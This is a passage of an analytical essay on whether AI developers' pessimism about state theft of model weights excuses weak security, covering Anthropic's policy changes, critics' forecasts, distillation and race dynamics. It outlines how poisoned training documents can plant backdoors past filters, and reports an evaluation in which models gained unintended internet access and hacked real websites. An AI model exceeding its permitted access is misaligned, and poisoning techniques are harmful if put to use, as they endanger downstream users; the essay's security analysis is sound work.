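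They add a test of Anthropic's sincerity. If collective action really is the problem, the company should be pushing hard for rules that bind everybody, and in early 2026 they thought it was doing less than its own argument required. It has done more since. It published a policy framework for advanced AI in July, and in October it set itself a January deadline to propose ways for governments to control the pace of AI development, or to explain why it had decided not to. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include placing outside evaluators in companies and setting speed limits on AI that improves itself. It is uncertain whether governments will adopt any of this, and a rule about pace wouldn't itself require developers to protect their weights, though it could give them time to do so.

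### What Anthropic has done since

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has the same two lists, with ASL-3 in Anthropic's own plan and SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic has revised both thresholds at which it recommends SL4. Under the newer definition of automated research, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and keeps overall progress steady, so the recommendation may apply later than some readers would expect.

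Anthropic sets out its current security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list with target dates. It grades its own progress and doesn't regard the goals as hard commitments. In February 2026 it promised to start between one and three security "moonshots", ambitious projects that might protect it against the best-resourced attackers in the world. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the candidates, including screening staff in high-risk jobs, studying whether confidential computing could cover all research on models, and making even internal researchers use models without direct access to the weights.

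By April 2 the company had chosen two. One was a small-scale trial of its main work under extreme security, using isolated networks with few, limited outside connections. The other was a way to prove that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This is mainly meant to detect tampering, but it might eventually help against theft too, since researchers have proposed a similar check to catch thieves who smuggle weights out among a model's answers.

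In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the isolation project from May 15 to September 30 and moved the project's staff to more general security improvements. It also reported that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Taken alone, this looks like the start of a self-fulfilling belief, in which doubt about isolation reduces the work that could make it feasible.

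But the company continued the project. In October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built trial environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had listed the controls it would need, begun to introduce some, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given priority to other work and had not built the physical security to match. It also had a working prototype of the check on answers, which had caught one harmless glitch.

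A convinced fatalist would have no reason to run this experiment, and it seems to have made the company at least somewhat more hopeful about isolation. There is reason for caution, because running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing all the research on it there, Anthropic hasn't yet turned the plan into a working system, and it evaluated its own work. It also hasn't published how much the trials reduced productivity, the figure that would help most in judging Karnofsky's claim about the burden of security.

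The company's main security goal is now to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. It keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. Separately, it aims by January 1, 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

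Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It recommends that the industry protect such systems at SL4, but the deadline for its own security improvements is several months later, and it hasn't said that they would amount to SL4. If the early date proves right, Anthropic could have a model that it believes should be protected against states before it has finished a less demanding programme.

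The company has shown that it will accept some delay. On November 30, 2026, it held back the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is for six weeks, and Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

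This doesn't reverse the February decision. The new protections are mainly meant to stop models from hacking without authorisation, and a model's weights can be stolen whether or not customers can use the model. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic can evidently give up some time for security, despite competition, when its leaders think it worthwhile. Amodei also argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. He is writing about AI in general, but that view is hard to reconcile with fatalism about theft.

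### What other developers aim for

Four other large developers published policies in 2025 that cover the security of their weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the kinds of security controls it requires for models with dangerous capabilities but doesn't tie them to RAND's levels. Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework cover theft more briefly. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not be current.

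| Developer | Published security aim | Stated limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Keep ASL-3; recommend SL4 to the industry for the most capable models | Won't commit to SL4 alone, but will delay its work in some cases if it leads or if all its competitors have strong protections |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Levels that rise with capability, up to SL4 for models that can automate AI research | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
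| OpenAI (April 2025) | Its own list of controls, from access management to outside audits | May adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Meta (February 2025) | Prevent theft of its most dangerous models | As far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | None given |

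None of the four gives the inevitability of theft as a reason for aiming lower. Google DeepMind and OpenAI refer to competitors, and Meta refers to feasibility and cost. The table also shows that Google DeepMind was already presenting its security levels as recommendations for the whole field a year before the February rewrite, so Anthropic was following a competitor at least as much as setting an example when it treated SL4 as a shared standard. That makes it harder to blame Anthropic if others now do the same, though imitation remains a concern.

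xAI's aim is the one that best fits the critics' suspicion. It promises protection against thieves without state backing and gives no target for states. Its leaders may think states are unstoppable, or that stopping them costs too much, or that it is somebody else's job. The text is compatible with all three. Meta's wording is also hard to interpret, because a company that thought nothing would work and one that merely wanted to save money could both call a measure impracticable. For a model whose weights Meta publishes, the question doesn't arise.

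### Futility, cost or competition?

A developer's reason for having weak security would affect what it promised to do about it. A company that thought protection was useless would have no reason to promise it under any conditions. One that found it too expensive might promise it if somebody else paid or the price came down. One that was mainly afraid of falling behind would promise it if its competitors did the same or if it had a large enough lead.

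Anthropic's promises fit the last description best. It says it will delay its own work for safety if it is clearly ahead, or if its competitors have strong protections and it doesn't. It has also asked for laws that would bind everyone. Neither the promise to delay nor the request for laws would make sense if effort made no difference. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's conditions also suggest that they think effort matters.

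The burden of strong security is harder to separate from competition, because most of that burden is lost time, and lost time matters mainly because competitors keep working. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead would distinguish the two. If Anthropic had a clear lead and still refused to slow down, the burden itself would be the likelier explanation. Nobody has seen this tested, and the promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

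Pessimism about security contributed to the decision to drop the commitment, since Karnofsky would have had far less reason to drop it if he had thought SL4 was achievable in two years at full speed. His pessimism, though, was about what a company can do by a certain date while keeping up with its competitors. Such a belief can still be self-confirming if it is mistaken. Anthropic's trials of isolated environments reduce that danger, and will reduce it more if the company publishes what they cost.

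This evidence comes only from what companies have chosen to publish. An executive who privately thought that states would get the weights regardless would have good reasons to say only that the company can't prevent theft alone, since admitting more would alarm customers and regulators and might encourage attackers. The lack of fatalism in public documents is therefore weak evidence of what leaders believe in private. It is better evidence of how they justify their decisions, and so far none has used the inevitability of theft to justify removing an existing protection.

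## Is it fatalism to say openly that theft is likely?

Someone who expects a state to steal a developer's weights can say so, keep quiet, or say something more hopeful. If pessimism leads developers to neglect security, keeping quiet may look responsible. People who make pessimistic forecasts reply that others need the information and that false confidence also does harm.

### The harm in false confidence

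Oliver Habryka made this reply in February 2026, in a comment on Karnofsky's explanation of the new RSP. Habryka, who describes his background in computer security as amateur, had long told people that protection against state-backed hackers was out of reach, and that they should assume Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirement before having to meet it. By his account, nearly every Anthropic employee he talked to dismissed this. Many told him to defer to Jason Clinton, the company's head of security, who they said considered Anthropic on track.

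Habryka thinks the employees' confidence led other people into strategic mistakes. In a conversation he says was common, someone would tell him how important it was to beat China to powerful AI, and he would answer that China would steal the weights. The other person would object that Anthropic had committed to stopping such thefts, and that if Anthropic could do it, OpenAI surely would too. Habryka believes some of these people would have chosen a different strategy if everyone had known that only drastic measures could keep states out.

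An optimistic forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is deciding whether to speed up AI development to gain a lead over a rival. The lead is worth 10 points if the weights stay safe. If the rival steals them, the government has sped up both sides and is 20 points worse off. Speeding up makes sense only if the chance of theft is below one in three. Officials who believe the chance is 20% expect to gain 4 points. If the chance is really 80%, they should expect to lose 14.

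Habryka may overstate how much of a lead a theft would remove, since a thief also needs the computing power and know-how to build on the stolen model. But a lead that a rival can cut from a year to a few months is still a poor reason to hurry. Ladish argues in *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* that theft could do further harm, because a developer may have to be very cautious to use a powerful model safely, and a rival desperate enough to steal the model is unlikely to take the same care.

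The evidence that Anthropic's confidence misled anyone is thin. It is mainly one critic's memories of private conversations, and his account of Clinton's view is third-hand. Another commenter had discussed the merits of SL5 with many funders and policy researchers about a year earlier, never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy, and thought that most outside work on stopping states from stealing weights came from RAND's report and *Situational Awareness*. Habryka answered that he meant people who don't work in computer security, including AI safety researchers, some of them at AI companies. Those people might well have believed Anthropic, but nobody has counted how many did.

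The February rewrite confirmed only part of Habryka's prediction. Anthropic did drop the requirement before it had to meet it, but that doesn't show the requirement was unachievable, because a company would also have had a reason to drop it if meeting it meant falling behind. Habryka says his complaint was that the goal was unachievable on almost any view, not that Anthropic would give up security to stay competitive. He argues that attackers have had the advantage for decades and that practically no large IT project has managed to keep states out. That record is a reasonable basis for a pessimistic forecast, though few of those projects were designed to isolate one enormous file from everything else.

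### When a promise sounds like a forecast

Anthropic's policy required the company to be able to keep states out, and people inferred a prediction that it would, though the policy made none. The inference was natural, since a company that promises to pause unless it can stop states seems to believe either that it can stop them or that it will pause.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear. When Habryka brought this up in 2026, Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy said, not whether Anthropic might change it. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then rewrites the promise a week later and shares them.

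Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct it. They still think the company was right to drop the promise, because they see only three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have left it behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have had a motive to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, as it did. Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep.

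This is a good argument for promising only what one intends to do, but a company can be honest that it won't pay for SL4 and still be wrong not to pay. The honesty also has a drawback, which Williams and Freund acknowledge. While the promise stood, a company that released a model without adequate protection risked a scandal, and now it risks a smaller one.

### Off track but solvable

Ladish's forecast in a 2024 talk was about as bleak as Habryka's. He said "we're screwed" if developers stayed on their current path, and he expected states to be able to steal weights "unless something changes". But he spent much of the talk on what could change.

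Ladish thought experts already knew how to secure most of the individual parts of an AI company's systems, but companies had no way to find out whether their defences would stop a leading intelligence service. They normally hire professional testers to attack them, but he thought state attackers were much better than the best testers, and testers can't legally plant spies or threaten people. He therefore wanted governments to help with testing, armed guards and staff screening. He didn't want them to take over the whole job, because the NSA and the FBI have been hacked too and most of the best defenders work for technology companies. He also said "Please go out there and show me that this is not true" about the suggestion that SL5 needed five years of research.

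Habryka would advise people to stop counting on a lead over China, and Ladish would advise them to build better defences with the government's help. Their advice is compatible, and anyone who thinks theft is likely but preventable has reason to follow both.

### True excuses

A forecast can be accurate and still serve as an excuse. A shopkeeper who leaves his door unlocked can truthfully say that a skilled burglar could pick any lock, but this doesn't excuse him, because most burglars aren't skilled and a lock would stop them. Likewise, a developer may be right that nothing would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, but that wouldn't excuse it for losing its weights to a criminal gang.

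A forecast is an excuse if the speaker would have behaved the same way without it. If a developer's leaders would spend the same amount on security whether they thought theft was 20% or 90% likely, the forecast isn't their reason for spending so little. Critics therefore can't tell whether a forecast is an excuse by checking its accuracy, and have to look at whether the developer's behaviour depends on it.

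### Does a forecaster answer for the effect?

One view is that a forecaster shares the blame if a developer gives up on security after hearing that theft is likely. People are generally responsible for harm they could foresee and easily avoid, and a doctor who knows a patient will stop taking a useful drug after hearing the odds has to think about how to present them. The opposite view is that the blame belongs to the executives who gave up, since nobody told them to. The forecaster also can't know whether a listener will give up or try harder.

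A forecaster's responsibility for weak security depends largely on their role. Habryka runs a forum and has no say in Anthropic's budget. An executive who predicts theft may also control the spending that would prevent it, and in that case can't blame anyone else for giving up.

It is harder to say whether a forecaster may understate the risk to keep effort up. The best argument for doing so comes from cases where the false forecast lowers the risk. Suppose she believes that theft is 80% likely, but the developer's leaders will make a serious effort only if they expect to succeed. She tells them 30%. They believe her and work hard, and the true chance falls to 50%, which is closer to her false forecast than to her honest one.

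But the officials in the earlier example also hear the 30% figure. They should speed up AI development only if the chance of theft is below a third, so they go ahead, expecting to gain 1 point. At the true chance of 50%, speeding up has an expected loss of 5 points. Habryka complains of the same kind of mistake, in which confidence that might have been good for a company's morale misled people who were making a different decision.

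Shading the forecast also stops working once people expect it. If leaders know that forecasters take off 50 points to protect morale, they will hear "30%", think "80%" and give up anyway. A forecaster who really means 30% will then struggle to convince anyone.

She can protect effort better by giving the true chance of theft both with and without it. If effort would help only a little, for example by cutting the chance from 90% to 85%, she should say so. She can still argue that five points are worth the money because a theft would do so much harm.

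She could also support a target that she doubts anybody will reach, as Karnofsky did in 2023. The danger, as Habryka's conversations show, is that other people take the target for a forecast. Karnofsky now thinks remote targets also motivate people less. He says he runs a faster 5K when he is trying to beat his own record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

A developer can avoid some of this confusion by publishing its odds of success next to its targets. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which lists targets the company has met, changed or abandoned, includes an example. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who searched for such workarounds in return for rewards, and Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. It finished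 almost three months early, with an automated system that matched or beat the best outsider in all 24 comparisons. Admitting doubt evidently didn't stop the work, though one success proves little and this task was much easier than stopping an intelligence service.

### Six questions

These questions help to tell a forecast of theft from an excuse:

1. Does it name the attacker, the asset and the period? "States will get everything in the end" can't turn out to be wrong, so it can't guide a decision either.
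2. Is it conditional on effort? A forecast that leaves this out is hard to tell from fatalism.
3. Does it say what would change it? Someone who can't imagine any contrary evidence has stopped forecasting.
4. Does spending follow from it? A developer that expects a state to attack should pay for whatever would still help, such as slowing the theft or noticing it sooner.
5. Does the speaker accept its inconvenient consequences? If a state is likely to steal a dangerous model, governments need a warning, and the developer should ask whether to build the model at all.
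6. Can outsiders check progress? If they can't, a developer can go on saying that protection is impossible long after it has stopped trying.

One bad answer doesn't turn a forecast into an excuse. People speak loosely, especially in comments on a forum.

### Habryka's comment

Habryka identifies the weights as the target and state-backed hackers, China in particular, as the attackers, but he gives no time frame. In the conversation he recounts, China steals the weights "if you make really powerful AI", whenever that happens.

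For most of the comment, he treats protection against states as unachievable, but near the end he adds "unless very drastic actions were taken", which turns what looked like fatalism into a conditional forecast. He doesn't say what the actions are, but an exchange further down gives some idea. Somebody pointed out that the US government already uses Claude to process classified information. Someone replied that those servers are probably reasonably secure, but that Anthropic also has to keep the weights in data centres connected to the internet. According to another reply, keeping them only on state-proof servers would halt a company's frontier training "for months, if not years". That would be a very large sacrifice, but a government or a group of companies might decide to accept it.

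Habryka admits that he isn't "super confident", but he doesn't say what would change his mind. He could have named a test, such as a developer holding out for several months against an NSA team.

The question about spending hardly applies to him, because he has no security budget and doesn't advise anybody to spend less or more. In November 2025 he had argued, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that corporate spies at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employers' business and reputation. He added that he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world, which gives him less reason to look hard for ways to improve security there.

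Habryka kept repeating his forecast to people who dismissed it and questioned his competence, so he did lose something by making it. But the forecast also suits his other views. He disagrees that beating China is so important, and he guesses that the ideal time for a developer to pause on its own has already passed. A forecast that makes racing look pointless supports both opinions. That doesn't make it wrong, just as Karnofsky's financial interests don't make Karnofsky's forecast wrong.

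His prediction about Anthropic's policy is the easiest to check, because anyone could see whether it came true, and it did. His prediction about theft is much harder to check, since a state would hide its success. Outsiders couldn't settle even his narrower claim about Amazon and Google. Anthropic replied that its ASL-3 protections covered cloud providers like everyone else, but that it couldn't discuss particular partners.

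### Karnofsky's post

Karnofsky makes a more exact forecast, about theft of the weights by state-backed programmes over roughly the next two years. The forecast also depends on effort, since he thinks a long enough pause could make protection possible.

He is vaguer about what would change his mind. He mentions that a powerful but safe AI might greatly speed up the work, but doesn't say how long a delay he would accept. Anthropic's trials of isolated networks could help answer that, but the company hasn't published the estimate of costs and timelines it planned to make.

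Anthropic does pay for protection that it doesn't expect to stop the strongest attackers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls. For example, a second employee has to approve any access to the weights, employees' devices run only approved software, and people with high-level access to the company's cloud systems have to log in again every hour. Several of the controls would also make theft harder for a state. Outsiders can't see how much Anthropic spends on security or whether that has risen or fallen since the rewrite. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its published safety goals, which would be a fairly cheap way to show that its pessimism isn't an excuse.

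The record on accepting inconvenient consequences is mixed. Karnofsky agrees with regulators who might conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. Anthropic also warns publicly that stopping highly capable state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for advanced AI that would classify the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which suggests that it doesn't see such theft as something to be accepted.

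But Karnofsky has moved away from a stricter standard that he once helped promote. In 2023 METR, which developed the idea of such policies with him, said that if a company carried on without adequate protections because its competitors wouldn't stop, it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone this down because of his "grey zone", in which a company can't prove its models either safe or dangerous. That may be realistic about the models, but it is a poor reason to say less about theft, because a company that doesn't know how dangerous its model is can still tell one government that it couldn't stop another from taking it.

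The most inconvenient response to the forecast would be to stop building models that states are likely to steal. Karnofsky considers this and argues against it, so his forecast supports the course that was also best for the company's business. Readers can reasonably ask him for more evidence than they would from someone whose forecast had cost him money.

Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's progress against its public roadmap, though the company grades its own progress. Anthropic redacts the public version but shows the full one to all its full-time employees. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the August edition of the company's risk assessment. He had been sceptical of these reports but found that this one revealed a lot that Anthropic could have withheld, some of it alarming. He also pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust,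 an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review and hadn't.

A company can also disclose only what it notices. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Even if a company were completely open about such failures, outsiders couldn't check Karnofsky's judgement that SL4 was out of reach.

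## Are there reasons to spend less on protecting weights that are not fatalistic?

A developer can accept that protection works and still decide to spend less on it. It might have more urgent security work to do, or think that a thief would gain little from the weights, or fear that well-protected weights would encourage countries to race each other to more powerful AI. Each of these reasons has some truth to it, and each would also be convenient for a company that just wanted to save money.

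### Sabotage as a bigger worry than theft

In July 2025, seven months before Anthropic dropped its promise about state attackers, Karnofsky was already considering a change of emphasis. He and others who worry about AI security had long treated theft of weights as the main risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he contrasts confidentiality (keeping secrets from attackers) with integrity (keeping attackers from tampering with a model). An attacker might sabotage the model so that it stops working, plant a backdoor (bad behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal triggers it), or make the model secretly loyal to somebody other than its owner.

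Karnofsky imagines ten companies with similar models. If three have perfect protection against theft, a state can steal from one of the other seven, so the world is hardly any safer. But if attackers have sabotaged seven of the ten models, the three intact ones will be very valuable. A company that spends money on preventing sabotage therefore does some good whatever its competitors do.

Protecting most companies' weights may do little to stop a state from stealing a model if the other companies stay unprotected. Suppose a state's attempt to rob an unprotected company succeeds 80% of the time. If seven of ten companies are perfectly protected and the state tries the other three, it has a 99% chance of getting at least one model. If nine are protected, the chance is still 80%. This reasoning doesn't apply if one company has a clear lead.

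The point about integrity is weaker than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 poisoning the training data of a popular coding agent, which then inserts subtle flaws into software at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Sound models at other companies wouldn't prevent that. They would help customers who knew which models to trust, but Banerjee and Aarne think that methods for checking a model's integrity are badly underdeveloped, and that testing only a model's behaviour is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

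The usual reply to Karnofsky is that a developer doesn't have to choose, because the same measures stop both thieves and saboteurs. He agrees that there is a lot of overlap. But it is only partial:

| Measure | Helps against theft? | Helps against tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on who can reach the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by a second person | Yes | Yes |
| Programmes to catch disloyal employees | Yes | Yes |
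| Re-running a sample of the model's answers on a trusted machine | Yes | Yes, if somebody has swapped the model for another |
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | Hardly |
| Checking a digital fingerprint of the weights | No | Yes, once training is over |
| Filtering the training data | No | Yes |
| Inspecting the finished model for backdoors | No | Yes |

Limits on outgoing data do so little against tampering because a saboteur needs to get data in, and the amount can be tiny. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They put the average document at 1,150 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the whole set is roughly a megabyte of text. An attacker can leave such documents on public websites and wait for the developer to collect them. Even if a filter catches 99.9%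 of them, the attacker only has to plant a thousand times as many, or about 287 million tokens, which is 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

Integrity and confidentiality can also conflict. If somebody can solve the storage problem, Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep a snapshot of a model at every training step so that they can trace tampering. Each snapshot would be another copy of the weights to guard. But integrity depends partly on secrecy, because an attacker who knows how the data filters work can write poisoned data that gets past them. A developer that neglected confidentiality altogether would therefore be easier to sabotage.

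Expert opinion gives Karnofsky some support. In *AI Security Priorities*, specialists ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance, but none of their top six projects by value for money was specifically about stopping theft. The first three were a public collection of security tools and guidance, standards for testing by skilled attackers, and plans for responding to incidents. These projects serve the whole field, however, so their high ranking doesn't show how a developer should divide its own budget.

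Two tests at the same company would provide better evidence. Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure and private security companies to try to poison the developers' models. If a developer ran both tests, spent the same extra amount on each problem and then ran the tests again, it would learn where the money had made more difference. It would still have to judge which kind of attack would do more harm.

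The preference for integrity is commercially convenient because customers care about integrity. Karnofsky says that a company that could prove its model was sound, when others' models weren't, could use this to win business. Few customers would pay extra to keep the weights out of China. If a developer really has moved money from preventing theft to preventing sabotage, its total spending on security shouldn't have fallen, and it should have kept the controls that serve both purposes. A developer that stops requiring a second person's approval before anyone accesses the weights has made sabotage easier as well as theft.

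### How much would a thief gain?

Banerjee suggests that a government in the race for advanced AI might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts they are worth that much. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If these open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the best secret ones, a thief takes a big risk to get a model only slightly better than the free ones.

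The best open-weight model is about three months behind publicly available closed models, by one careful estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it had grown only because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

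Other measures give longer gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the tests with secret questions are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain.

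Distillation may be one reason the gap is so small. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), NSA, CISA and the FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this has made their own models much quicker and cheaper to develop. The companies got around bans on Chinese users through resellers known as "transfer stations". Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it then used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro.

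Defences around the weights would not have stopped this. Ten billion tokens is about 40 gigabytes of text, around a hundredth of the size of a frontier model's weights, and it left through accounts that looked like those of paying customers. A developer might reasonably spend its next million dollars on catching distillers. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies.

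It is less clear how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. In the spring, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular company's work. The agencies now call it the "critical core", but they infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile but not of how good their models would have been without it.

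Distillation is also a poor substitute for theft. A White House memo in April said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. A model's overall scores can hide weakness in the abilities that a spy would most want. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, before releasing the weights. A state that stole an American model could remove its safeguards and use everything the model had learned.

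Above all, distillers can only copy a model they can query. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best open model and the best one worth stealing could be much longer than his three months. Anthropic kept distillers away from its new models in November by holding them back, but a thief could still have taken the weights. A lead of a few months may also matter more than it seems. If an unreleased model made research five times faster, three months with it would produce as much progress as 15 months without it.

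Stolen weights are useless without computing power, so they are worth less to thieves who have little of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers improve models mainly by having them do more calculation for each answer, while the amount of training levels off. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for this calculation, which could cost far more than training if the thief used the model as widely as its owner did. This would deter a criminal gang, but it would matter much less to a state with large data centres that wanted the model for a few hundred researchers or hackers. A distiller also needs computing power and has to pay for training.

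This argument supports relaxing the protection of old models. Once anyone can download an equally good model, a developer has less reason to guard its own, unless its own has dangerous abilities that the open one lacks. The argument gives almost no reason to spend less on protecting a new model that nobody outside the company has used.

The fight against distillation should provide some evidence of how much stolen weights would help Chinese companies. If American companies manage to block distillation and the three-month gap grows to nine, then distillation was much of the reason the gap was small, and the weights will be more worth stealing than before. If the gap stays at three months, Chinese companies can evidently get that close by other means, and stolen copies of released models would gain them little. Developers could clarify how much unreleased models are worth stealing by disclosing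 how far ahead of the released ones they are, though they have commercial reasons not to.

A company that uses this argument as an excuse will probably contradict itself by telling investors that its lead is worth billions of dollars while telling its security team that nobody would gain much from stealing the weights. If the company believes the argument, it should be able to name the models it now guards less closely and explain why the newest ones aren't among them.

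### Could secure weights speed up a race?

Habryka wanted people to know that theft was likely because knowing this makes racing China look less attractive. The same reasoning can count against security, because a lead would be worth more if the weights were harder to steal, and countries might take more risks to get it.

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to get there first. The real world is somewhere in between, and each improvement in security moves it towards the second extreme.

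A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose two states are competing, and whichever finishes second has a chance s of stealing the winner's model. Coming first and keeping the lead is worth W, watching the rival keep the lead is worth L, and the outcome in which both have the model is worth S. The advantage of coming first over coming second is then

[(1 − s)W + sS] − [(1 − s)L + sS] = (1 − s)(W − L).

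If W is 10 and L is −10, coming first is worth 4 points when theft is 80% likely and 16 points when it is 20% likely. Suppose that cutting corners raises a state's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points but loses it 2 points through accidents and expense. The higher chance of coming first is worth 0.8 points on average when theft is 80% likely, which is less than the state loses, and 3.2 points when theft is 20% likely, which is more. If only one state improves its security and S is 0, the value of coming first rises from 4 to 10 points for both states. It rises for the state that didn't improve its security because that state now has more to lose by coming second.

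*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more cautious version of the same point. States race in the hope of a decisive lead over every rival. The paper argues that such a lead is less likely than advocates of racing tend to assume, partly because rivals can steal or distil models, and that this should modestly lower the expected benefits of racing. It also allows that developers might learn, with AI's help, to prevent such attacks reliably, which would remove that part of the case against racing.

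When the two states are equally secure, S cancels out of the formula, so the argument doesn't account for how bad it would be if both had the model. That outcome could be a disaster without changing how much either state wants to come first. Weak protection might therefore slow the race and still make the world more dangerous, because it gives copies of powerful models to the kind of desperate, careless rival Ladish worried about. *Hot Take* leaves misuse aside for brevity and concedes that anyone who mainly worries about it has a much stronger reason to want security. The post suggests that companies in an obviously insecure world might at least see that others would misuse dangerous abilities and decide not to create them.

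Weak security would slow the AI race only if the people leading and funding it took theft seriously before it happened, and there are signs that they don't. *Hot Take* calls it puzzling that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build human-level AI, when by this reasoning investors should have expected governments to steal it. Investors may have expected to profit from customers who wouldn't switch to a foreign spy agency's copy, or they may not have thought about theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games that simulated a race to advanced AI. Players stole weights or research secrets in nearly every game, and the victims were often surprised to find, near the end, that their work might have been for nothing. Governments may not behave as these players did, but if real leaders are equally unprepared, weak security won't prevent the race,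 and the thefts will happen too.

Karnofsky doubts that incentives of this kind explain much of the race. He thinks too many companies want to win and either don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If so, a somewhat bigger prize wouldn't change their behaviour much. He also thinks a secure lead could reduce the danger. If the United States were well ahead, it could propose that everyone slow down, and nobody could win by breaking the agreement, as a country could if two were nearly level. But a country with a secure lead might use it to go faster instead.

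In the same interview, Wiblin raised the related argument that better protection against sabotage could do harm, because the United States and China might not dare to race if each feared that the other had planted backdoors in its models. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen, but thought the two governments might well race anyway, because each would expect the other to take the risk.

Researchers could test the argument about theft fairly cheaply with simulation games. They could tell half the groups that theft is almost certain and the other half that it is impossible, then compare how fast the groups race and how many safety measures they skip. Evidence from real decisions would be better. If fear of theft deters investors, a developer should find it harder to raise money after news that its security is poor. Government papers on whether to fund a race would show whether officials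 had considered theft at all.

This would be the strangest of the three arguments coming from a frontier developer, which is itself in the race. If its leaders believed that secure weights made racing too tempting, they could slow down, which would reduce the danger directly, though it would cost them far more than good security. To be consistent, they would also have to object to everything else that makes a lead valuable, including the secrecy of their own research. A company that applies the argument only to its security budget is probably trying to save money.

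## How can a developer expect theft and still protect its weights in earnest?

Suppose a developer's leaders have none of these reasons to spend less. They think a state will probably steal the weights within two years, and they ask their security team to prevent it. The team may not seem to be trying in earnest, because people who try hard at something usually expect to succeed. Philosophers have worked on a more ordinary version of this problem.

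### Trying against the odds

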